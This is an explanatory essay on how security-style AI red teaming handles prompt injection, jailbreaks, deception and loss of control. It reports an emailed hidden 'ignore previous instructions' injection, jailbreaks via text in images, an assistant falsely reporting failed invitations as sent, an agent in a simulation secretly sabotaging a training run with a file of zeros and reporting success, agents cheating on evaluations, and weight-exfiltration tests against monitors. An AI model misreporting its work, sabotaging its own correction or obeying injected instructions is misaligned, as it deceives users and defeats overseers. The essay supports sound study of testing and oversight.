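# How product-security framing shapes which AI risks red teams look for

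## Red teaming, security and safety: the terms and the question

In AI red teaming, a group called a red team tries to make an AI system fail so that its owners can learn how it fails before others do. Many red teams work like product security (or application security) teams, which protect a software product and its users from attackers. These red teams look for ways to abuse the product, try them, and report the vulnerabilities they find. AI systems also carry risks that don't involve an attacker, and risks to people who have never used the product. It is an open question how well a team that looks for attacks will find these risks, and whether its work leaves money and time for other tests.

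An email assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might be able to read a user's messages, send replies and open company files. If a scammer emails the user an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address, hidden in white text on a white background, the assistant may read it and carry it out. This attack is called prompt injection. It hides instructions in material a model reads to make the model act against its user or operator. Companies are handing more work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This creates more opportunities for prompt injection because many of those tasks involve outside emails and websites, as NIST, the US standards institute, noted in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

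CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses nearly the same case in a survey of red-teaming tools to explain threat models. A threat model states who might cause harm, by what means, to what, and with what result. In CSET's version, attackers who know something about the assistant use hidden instructions, and the company's finances or plans become public. The threat model determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as harmful. A company may write its own, as Microsoft does, or draw on a published list of risks, such as those of OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Testing usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. These figures often appear in a system card, the report on testing and findings that a developer publishes with a model.

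The same assistant might also help its user make a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, though the resulting answer may not be useful to someone making a weapon. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking autonomously. A model can have such a capability whether or not jailbreaks work on it. Developers usually address dangerous capabilities in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

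Now suppose that the user asks the assistant to send forty invitations, the mail server rejects half of them, and the assistant reports that all forty went out. Nobody has attacked the system, but the assistant has engaged in deception, which means that a model causes false beliefs in its users, developers or testers about its actions, abilities or aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines such behaviour only by outputs and their effects, so the term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. This kind of deception is one form of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. One test for it, "Lazy Checklist", gives a model unrealistic tasks and checks whether it falsely marks them as complete. The test measures a propensity, meaning how often a model does something when nobody has attacked it, rather than whether it can.

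The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a wider definition that covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares the EU definition with the one in an earlier edition of the safety report, and finds it plausible that systems already on the market meet the EU definition but implausible that they meet the earlier edition's. The wider sense, that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, is more useful for discussing testing, because a red team can check whether an agent keeps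 working after an order to stop but cannot stage a catastrophe.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in the Cold War, when red teams played the Soviet Union in simulations. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had teams that posed as attackers to test classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to test their networks in much the same way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up a different kind of red team to challenge assumptions and break up groupthink among planners.

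Majumdar and colleagues regard this questioning of assumptions as the original purpose of red teaming, and they complain that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in existing models. A red team in the older sense could have asked whether an email assistant should be allowed to send anything at all.

The term "red teaming" came to AI from computer security. In August 2023 thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up for a competition, co-hosted by the White House, to make eight language models misbehave. Participants coaxed models into answering maths problems wrongly or giving away a fake credit card number. At the time, CSET criticised this kind of exercise in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) for having too little to do with security. It argued that typing clever prompts is more like stress testing than a break-in, and that such exercises neglect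 threats such as theft of the model itself. The worry that security crowds out everything else is therefore fairly new, since informed observers in 2023 were worried that red teaming neglected security.

The research literature does not suggest that security professionals have taken over AI red teaming either. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on computer-security red teams, using an earlier review. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the standard security stages of scanning a system and analysing its vulnerabilities. The papers show two communities that work largely apart, though published work is a poor guide to what companies do in private.

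Governments at first used the term very broadly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could include discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", as well as misuse. Elsewhere, the order listed evading human control through deception among the dangers of powerful models, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and automated hacking. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, observed that the definition went well beyond what security people mean by red teaming and did not necessarily require an adversarial attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) called the definition strikingly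 vague because it did not specify which risks a team should look for or who should be on it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In 2026 the administration partly reversed course with an order on voluntary government testing of new models, as Alabama Public Radio reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The main cause of alarm was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model whose release the company had limited because it could find and exploit software flaws.

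### Security and safety

The usual way to sort these risks is by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as the property of a system to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything changed. The checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because the eavesdropper can compute a new one. For that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

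Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety, which protects the outside world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They add that safety testers have traditionally looked at how often accidents happen, which can be estimated from a large sample. By that measure, a failure that occurs once in a million uses may be tolerable. Security testers look for the worst case, because an attacker who learns how to cause that failure can trigger it every time.

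Both ways of distinguishing security from safety work for the scammer's email and for an accidental malfunction, but they work badly for misuse. A user who wants weapons advice has hostile intent, but the assistant does what that user wants, and the victims are third parties. Lin and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a security failure but also list harmful instructions among the safety concerns of chatbots, so the same advice seems to change category if the model gives it without being jailbroken. Qi and colleagues use a similar case to explain a disagreement about jailbreaks. Critics say that the bomb-making instructions people extract from chatbots are too naive to endanger anyone. A security researcher can answer that the refusal is part of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a failure whatever the output. Both arguments have merit, and a red team that only counts broken refusals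 will not learn which of the answers were dangerous.

A scheming model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and conceals this from them, fits no better. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all of them people. Sinha and colleagues write that with misalignment, "the software itself is presented as the adversary", and they see a parallel in how security teams think about disloyal employees. The parallel helps, but the model, unlike an employee, is also the product being sold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes models that can tell a test from real use, which makes frequencies measured in testing less trustworthy. A model that behaves differently in the two settings could pass any number of tests without showing how it will behave in real use.

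The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Qi and colleagues apply it to everything from toxic chatbot replies to rogue AI. Many product teams use it for harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. Many frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, use it for catastrophic risk, a usage that Lin and colleagues trace to debates about superintelligence in the mid-2000s. A company can therefore truthfully say that it tested an assistant for both security and safety even if nobody checked whether the assistant lies about failed tasks.

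### Displacement, blind spots and misclassification

The claim that product security crowds out other risks can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. One is displacement, meaning that security testing takes money, staff or time that other tests would otherwise have had. Showing this requires evidence of what would have happened without the security testing. A company that reports spending nine-tenths of its red-team budget on prompt injection and nothing on deception may not know how to build a good deception test, may think the risk remote, or may have no customers asking for one. It may also have run the test and not disclosed the results. Better evidence of displacement would be a staffing plan that moved people off a deception test to meet a security deadline, or a comparison of two similar developers, only one of which came under a new security requirement.

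Narrow coverage can arise even without a security team. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Harder areas may have gone entirely untested.

Security work might also free resources. In *AI Red Teaming*, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argue that AI testing belongs inside ordinary software testing, partly because companies save time and money by avoiding parallel processes. Those savings could fund tests for deception, but the parallel process a company avoids could also be the one that would have run those tests. We could find out which happens only by checking spending records.

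An experiment by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, comes closest to a proper counterfactual. They took instructions from five real red-team exercises, had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not much less than the factor of about 1.31 from changing the model under attack. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". However, all 45 versions asked for attacks, so the experiment did not compare a security brief with a brief to look for unprovoked deception. Its design would suit that comparison because it keeps the testers, models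 and number of attempts the same and changes only the brief.

A security method has a blind spot if it cannot detect a certain risk on any budget, whereas a larger budget would fix displacement. In an example from CSET's survey, a tool that uses prompt injection to extract confidential data from an office assistant does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own. To establish a blind spot, someone would have to run the security method at full strength on a model with a known fault, such as one trained to report failed tasks as finished, and check whether the fault changes any of the results.

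Opinions differ on how deep such limits go. Sinha and colleagues report the view that computer security would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming at a time of rapid change. They reject it because attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. That reasoning works for the scammer's email but not for the forty invitations, where nobody is looking for a way in. Spring and Bawa have a better reply: software testing has dealt with accidents for decades. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to several deaths in 1986. The limit may therefore lie much more in the particular methods that AI red teams have borrowed from security than in software testing itself.

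The misclassification claim is that a sign of one risk is found but recorded and fixed as another. For example, a tester notices the false report about the invitations but files it as a faulty status message. An engineer corrects the message, but the model remains as likely to misreport failures. To test this claim, researchers have to trace a single finding from the test log through the bug report to the repair. They also have to get a second reader to judge the original behaviour without seeing the label, and repeat the test on a different task after the repair. If the false reports have stopped on that task too, the wrong label did little harm.

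## Who orders a red-team test and what they ask for

A red team usually starts work when a client orders a test. The client may be a product team in the same company, an outside customer or a government. The client names the system to test, sets a deadline and agrees with the testers on rules of engagement, which state what they may target and what methods they may use. The client also specifies a deliverable, often a report that lists vulnerabilities and suggests repairs.

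Each of these terms narrows the search. Suppose the makers of the email assistant order a two-week test before launch. The scope covers only the finished product, so nobody examines the underlying model without its filters. Two weeks is long enough to send the assistant thousands of malicious emails but too short to watch it through months of office work. To protect real people, the rules of engagement confine the testers to a mock mailbox whose server accepts every message, so the assistant never has a failure to misreport. The makers also want steps for reproducing every fault, which are hard to supply for a false report that appears in one run out of fifty. The makers had a sensible reason for each decision and didn't choose to ignore deception.

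Red-team orders vary a good deal in how open they are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two tests that Microsoft ran before launching its Bing chatbot in 2023. More than 20 specialists in law, policy, security and other fields first probed OpenAI's raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's safeguards or a fixed list of risks, to find as many ways for it to fail as they could. Later, more than 50 specialists tested the chatbot itself in weekly sprints, using the list of risks from the earlier work. A narrow order like this does less harm if somebody has the authority to widen it. The specialists still found new risks, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them.

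For its own test of GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, fairness and alignment research. It chose the fields partly by the risks earlier models had shown and partly by what users wanted to use the technology for. Although this test included alignment researchers, choosing fields by past failures tends to miss risks that earlier models were too weak to pose.

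In 2023, Anthropic instead ordered a test of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. They first worked out which steps a model might make easier and which tasks would reveal its ability to help. To measure that ability, Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak its models, a technique for attacking a product, and gave them a private interface without the monitoring on its public products. The company reasoned that one alarming answer does not make a model dangerous, because a weapon-maker needs reliable help with many tasks.

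Google DeepMind automated much of the search for harmful answers in a test of its Gopher model. One language model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. The method produced about 500,000 questions, a small share of which drew offensive replies. The testers also looked for leaked data, contact details and bias against groups. This kind of test can try a very large number of questions, but it finds only what the scoring model can detect in a reply, so a polite message saying that forty invitations have gone out would pass.

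The client also decides how much access to give testers. Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in loss-of-control risks, argued in a May 2026 memorandum that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them look inside a model as well as at its answers. One reason is that models can recognise a test. If the client provides only the finished product, testers cannot look inside the model.

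### Microsoft's operations

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for traditional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (which connect a model to other software) and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three-quarters were therefore software built around a model.

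The team's founder wrote in SC Media that the team had tested every flagship model on Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models, every flagship Copilot and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. That list matches the company's launches. A team that tested only for launches would miss a risk that appears earlier, such as an agent misbehaving while it helps write the company's own code, though another team might be watching for it.

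In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it has since looked increasingly for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms. The team has also kept testing for data theft, leaked passwords and ways to run an attacker's code on Microsoft's machines.

This record is evidence against the simplest version of displacement. A team that began with security took on a different kind of test, and its security work did not stop that testing from growing. However, the number of products also grew, until the team could no longer test them by hand and built an automated tool, PyRIT. When the total amount of work is rising, one kind can grow without reducing another. Operation counts are also a poor measure of effort, since a week spent on harmful images and three months spent on a break-in each count as one operation.

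The growth is also little evidence that the team tests for deception, because by "safety" the team means illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and child abuse material. Microsoft's website describes the team as one of the industry's first "to cover both security and responsible AI", but a team can cover both without checking whether an assistant lies about its work. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to test for persuasion, deception and self-replication among their field's open problems. The team did not yet know how to run a deception test, so it is hard to blame security work for the absence of one, although that work may have taken time that someone could have used to design it.

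The team also skips tests for harms it expects a model to be too weak to cause. For example, a small model with rudimentary knowledge of chemical or biological weapons may not need tests for those risks. This is a sensible way to save money, but it works only if someone has already measured what the model can do.

### How companies divide the work

Microsoft divides the work among several groups. The red team identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. The company's Office of Responsible AI helps define which content counts as harmful, while partner teams run standard safety benchmarks. The red team calls in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, because neither its own members nor an AI judge can reliably tell which answers in those fields are dangerous.

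A product team can easily act on a finding about its own filters, permissions or status messages. It may be much less able to change a tendency of the underlying model, such as reporting failed tasks as done, especially if another company trained that model.

For GPT-4, OpenAI put alignment researchers in the same pool of testers as experts on cybersecurity and education, whereas Anthropic ran its biology project apart from product testing, with its own experts and interface. A separate project protects specialist work from a launch deadline, but it can also lead product testers to assume that another team is testing for deception. That assumption is harmful if no other team is.

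The numbers available for these tests are too coarse to show whether the tests displaced other work. The 50 Bing testers and 41 GPT-4 experts are counts of participants, each of whom may have given an afternoon or several months. Anthropic's 150 hours cover time with outside experts but not the time staff spent preparing the tasks and analysing the answers. None of these figures is a budget or shows what the same people would otherwise have worked on.

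### What customers can buy

A company that builds a product on another firm's model can buy red teaming as a service. *Red teaming*, a page in OpenAI's developer guide, describes the practice as a way to "probe AI systems for misuse and security risks before deployment". Business customers can get a managed service for their applications and agents. Others can use Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile test cases and helps developers inspect the results.

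Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test. Such rules are normal in security, where testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime. But they limit the test to what the customer controls, which is usually the application and seldom the training of the model inside it.

OpenAI distinguishes red teaming from evals, which test whether a system behaves as intended. By this distinction, the forty invitations belong mainly to evals, because a mail server rejecting messages is not an attack. Red teaming could be defined broadly enough to include them, since OpenAI also mentions "unexpected inputs". The company adds that mature testing programmes often use both methods, so deception can still be tested when red teaming is treated as product security. The risk is that a customer buys only the red-team test and treats a clean report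 as an assessment of the whole product. OpenAI is only one seller, and its guide is better evidence of what sellers offer than of what customers request.

### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

Governments also order tests, and in 2025 both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their main AI testing bodies. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the new name as a change of direction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the British institute's partnership with a defence ministry laboratory as a sign of a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI.

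The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, showed signs of both change and continuity. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Yet Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much work on bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

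The institute's later work supports what he said. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written under the new name, describes a team for autonomous systems. This team studies whether models can get around the controls on them and how prone they are to "severely misaligned actions", such as trying to escape human control permanently. It built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate job as another AI system monitors it. The team evaluates models before and after release. It maps the risks partly with accident-analysis methods from aviation and nuclear power, fields that have long studied disasters without an attacker.

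In a blog post on its technical work, the AI Security Institute assigned misuse to a safeguards team and loss of control to its control and alignment teams. The institute also leads a £15 million fund for alignment research, whose partners include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project*. In October 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and still listed alignment and control in its mission. So Britain kept testing for loss of control when it changed the institute's name. It widened the meaning of "security" to include threats from a model itself, and left bias to others.

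One of the institute's own security tests was meant to measure ability but also revealed something about the agents' propensities. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute explains that it gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. It was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

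The American case is less clear. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Loss of control could count as a demonstrable risk, since testers can show in a laboratory that a model evades a shutdown order. But Lutnick did not mention it, and he raised "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI systems.

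Misalignment returned to the centre's agenda as a security problem. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register invited comments on the security of AI agents. It covered outside attacks and planted backdoors, as well as models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue misaligned objectives or follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent. NIST acknowledged that such models can do harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

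The questions in the notice concern these models as threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the properties that computer security traditionally protects. An agent that deletes a company's files unprompted is clearly such a threat. The forty invitations are harder to classify, because the false report leaks no secrets and interrupts no service. It threatens integrity only if the assistant's own messages count as data to protect. Researchers at Princeton University objected to the emphasis on misaligned objectives for another reason. They found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions, and argued that this is a threat even if the agent is neither misaligned nor under attack.

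The centre has looked at some unprovoked behaviour. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman on the centre's research blog, discusses agents that cheat on tests, and the centre has used AI tools to search test records for such cases. This work is relevant to deception, but its immediate purpose is to make test scores trustworthy. It doesn't measure how often the same agents would cheat an employer.

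It is unclear whether the centre now tests American models for loss of control. Inviting comments on a risk doesn't show that the centre tests for it, and outsiders can no longer check because, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre has stopped publishing its research. It has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026.

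The recent American testing plans that are public concentrate on what people could do with a model. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. Displacement is easier to imagine at a centre with $10 million than at one with eight times as much, but only the centre's spending by topic could show whether it happened.

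### The complaint from security practitioners

Some security practitioners have the opposite worry, that fascination with the novel failures of AI draws attention away from ordinary security. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that many discussions of AI security overlook old problems such as outdated software, careless error handling and passwords left in program code. They cite a flaw in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot transmitted their replies, which clever prompting could not have fixed. The replies were encrypted, but an eavesdropper could see the length of each small piece of text and use this to reconstruct much of the conversation.

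This supports part of CSET's 2023 complaint that public red-team exercises had too little to do with security. It doesn't show that content tests or worries about loss of control took money from security teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe what people discuss, and their own team kept testing for ordinary flaws as its content work grew.

These security professionals also complain that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user and overlooks the ways a system can fail by accident. They argue that a harmful answer is probably worse if an innocent user triggers it than if someone had to work to extract it. They think the field neglects outdated software too, and gives too much attention to sophisticated attacks on models, which real attackers rarely need.

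### Testing as reassurance

A client may also order a test to calm the public. In *Security practices in AI development*, security studies scholars Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that red teaming helps companies make safety claims that their methods cannot support. They borrow the idea of securitization from research on terrorism and migration, where it refers to the routines by which officials and companies gain the standing to declare something safe or dangerous.

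Spelda and Stritecky begin their argument with software testing. Even a simple program can run in more ways than anyone can test, so testers have to predict the rest from a sample. That prediction depends on assumptions about where the undiscovered errors lie. Language models make the problem worse because they accept almost any text, and a model that deceives its testers may behave well during tests and misbehave afterwards. Policymakers still demand guarantees that testing cannot provide. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that companies instead offer repeated rounds of training and red teaming, along with public promises, and that these manage people's unease about powerful AI built behind closed doors for profit.

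The gap exists, but it does not prove that companies order tests to reassure the public, or that the tests are useless. The Bing testers found risks that Microsoft then investigated, whatever its motive for ordering the test. Internal orders and correspondence would be better evidence of motive. If companies do order tests for reassurance, we should expect them to favour tests that produce a number that improves, because a falling attack success rate makes a better announcement than an unresolved question about deception.

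Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that technical work alone cannot guarantee safety, but they give red teaming the more modest aim of making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain, through repeated rounds of testing and repair. This works well against scammers, who will look for an easier target. It does not help with the forty invitations, because the assistant would misreport them no matter how much an attack cost.

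## Who counts as the attacker

A red team has to decide whose role to play. Security testers usually pose as a criminal or a hostile state and look for harm that such an attacker could do. An AI red team that works the same way will learn what people can do with a model or to it, but may never ask what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it.

### Microsoft's threat model

The threat model of Microsoft's AI red team has five main parts, which Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate with a copilot that summarises a user's emails. The system is what the team tests, here the copilot and the software around it. The actor is the person the testers imitate, in this case a scammer. The tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack, from its broad stages down to the steps for repeating it. Here, the scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and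 show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, which here is that language models have trouble telling their operator's instructions apart from the text they are processing. The impact is the resulting harm. If the user clicks the link, it could steal data or install malware.

Where possible, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from two catalogues run by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Despite this vocabulary, the actor on the form can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, rather than an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to begin with the impact and work backwards to how someone could cause it. A tester can therefore start from a harm, such as a user believing something false, and only later ask who or what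 would cause it.

The range of impacts is narrower than the range of actors. Microsoft sorts impacts into security and safety. Security impacts include stolen or altered data, stolen passwords, and attacks on the model itself. Safety impacts are illegal or harmful content. A tester who starts with this list is unlikely to think of an assistant that falsely reports sending forty invitations, because the false report does not clearly belong in either category.

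Bullwinkel and colleagues fill in the form for five real tests. The actor is a person, not a model, in all five, and is hostile in three. In the first of those three, a model that reads images refuses most typed requests for help with illegal activities, so an adversarial user gets its help by writing the request on a picture. In the second, a scammer connects a jailbroken model to speech software and uses it to talk victims into a fraud. In the third, an adversarial user uploads a malicious video file to break into a service that runs an outdated video-processing program. The actors in the other two tests mean no harm. One is a user in distress, whom the testers played in conversations about bereavement, depression and self-harm. The other is an average user who asks an image generator for pictures of a secretary or a boss without specifying their gender.

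The form for the distressed user lists "defense evasion" as a tactic. Someone who is grieving isn't trying to get past defences, so the label describes the tester's role-playing, not the user. The team ran the test anyway and recorded the impact as possible damage to the user's mental health, which is broader than harmful content. The team seems willing to stretch its categories when it cares about a risk that doesn't fit them.

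The image test is the closest precedent for a test of deception. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders of the people in the pictures by hand. This measured a propensity of the generator without anyone having to attack it. The same procedure would work for the email assistant. Testers could ask it 50 times to send 40 invitations through a server that rejects half of them, and count the false reports. So a red team with a security background can detect unprovoked behaviour, at least when it already knows what to count.

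### Entering a deceptive model in the form

Suppose a tester finds the false report about the invitations and tries to enter it in Microsoft's form. The obvious actor is the user, who asked for the invitations in good faith. The table compares that entry with one that lists the assistant as the actor. Microsoft's definition excludes the assistant because it describes the actor as a "person or persons".

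| Field | User as actor | Assistant as actor |
|---|---|---|
| System | The email assistant and the mail server | The same |
| Actor | An ordinary user with no hostile intent | The assistant, whose intent is unknown |
| Tactics and techniques | None, because the user makes a normal request | Telling the user that failed work succeeded |
| Procedure | Ask for forty invitations while the server rejects half | The same |
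| Weakness | The model tends to report failed tasks as done | Nobody compares the assistant's report with the server's records |
| Impact | The user relies on a false report, and twenty guests hear nothing | The same |

If the tester lists the user as the actor, they can fill in most of the form. The empty tactics field is only a nuisance. The impact field is a bigger problem, because the tester can describe the harm but has no category for it. If the team then counts its findings by category, someone has to leave this one out or put it under a heading such as altered data. Either choice would be a minor misclassification, even though the tester understood what went wrong.

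Making the assistant the actor doesn't supply the missing category, but it changes the weakness and therefore the repair. If the user is the actor, the weakness lies in the model, and the natural repair is more training. Treating the assistant as the actor moves the weakness to whatever lets the false report go unnoticed. The natural repair is then an automatic check of the server's records, though a careful company would want both repairs.

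The change would matter more for an agent that hides its actions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent at an AI lab objected to a planned training run. The agent secretly supplied a file of zeros so that the run changed nothing, then reported success. If the actor must be a person, the only candidates are the colleagues who wanted the run to go ahead, and the form has no obvious place for what the agent did. If the actor can be the agent, every field is easy to fill. The agent altered data and avoided detection, both familiar to security teams, and the weakness was software that loaded the file without checking it.

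A red team that added the model to its list of actors would still need to work out how to test it. Microsoft's testers imitate their actors. Imitating a deceptive assistant could show them whether a company's checks would catch one, but to learn how often the real assistant deceives anyone, they would have to put it in a suitable situation and watch. They would also have to judge its intent. Lynch and colleagues try to work out whether a model overlooked a problem or recognised it and went ahead, because the two cases need different safeguards. They look at how the model acts when they vary the scenario and at its written reasoning, which they treat with caution because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

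Bullwinkel and colleagues invite other teams to adapt their form, which they don't claim is complete, and they count deception among the "dangerous capabilities" that the field still has to learn to probe. This wording treats deception as a capability rather than a tendency. A capability test might resemble the scam test, in which the testers examined what a human scammer could achieve with a persuasive model. An assistant could do badly on such a test and still misreport half of its failures to users who have no reason to doubt it. The form dates from January 2025, and Microsoft has since published a separate list of the ways agents fail, so the team may record such cases differently now.

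### Should AI red teaming join cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, which tests computer systems by imitating attackers. They argue that the two fields need each other, based on a comparison of 99 AI papers with 69 cybersecurity papers. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described agreeing on goals and rules with a client beforehand, or breaking into the ordinary software around a model. Academics often have no client, so the missing stages may reflect academic publishing more than company practice.

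The gain for AI red teams that Sinha and colleagues stress most is better threat modelling. A cyber red team chooses particular attackers, studies their goals, resources and habits, and looks for the weaknesses those attackers would probably use. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip this step. Jailbreak researchers, for instance, may report a slightly higher attack success rate without checking whether an attacker could find the same information through a web search. Sinha and colleagues also want AI teams to share better tools and disclose flaws more widely. They cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

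Cyber red teams would learn from AI researchers in return. An AI failure may have no identifiable bug or known fix, and it may appear only in rare situations. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise security teams to repeat tests under varied conditions, develop ways to find rare failures and consult specialists such as psychologists and virologists. This advice would help a team catch, for example, a false report that appears in one run out of fifty.

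Other parts of the proposal would give such findings lower priority. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams deal mainly with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. They also advise AI teams to base attacker profiles on real attacks and to rank weaknesses partly by how likely someone is to exploit them. Nobody exploits an assistant's tendency to misreport its failures, so a team using this ranking would put it near the bottom. Sinha and colleagues allow for speculative threat models, especially in research, but a product team with two weeks will probably start with those based on documented attacks.

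The merger would not entirely exclude misalignment, since Sinha and colleagues suggest thinking of a misaligned model as something like a disloyal employee. In September 2025, however, they judged that misaligned systems posed "very little risk" or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. As evidence of the low risk, they cited a 2020 article on AI systems that meet the letter of a goal in unintended ways, and an experiment in which models cheated at chess. They added that the concern might grow as agents became more capable and interacted more with the real world.

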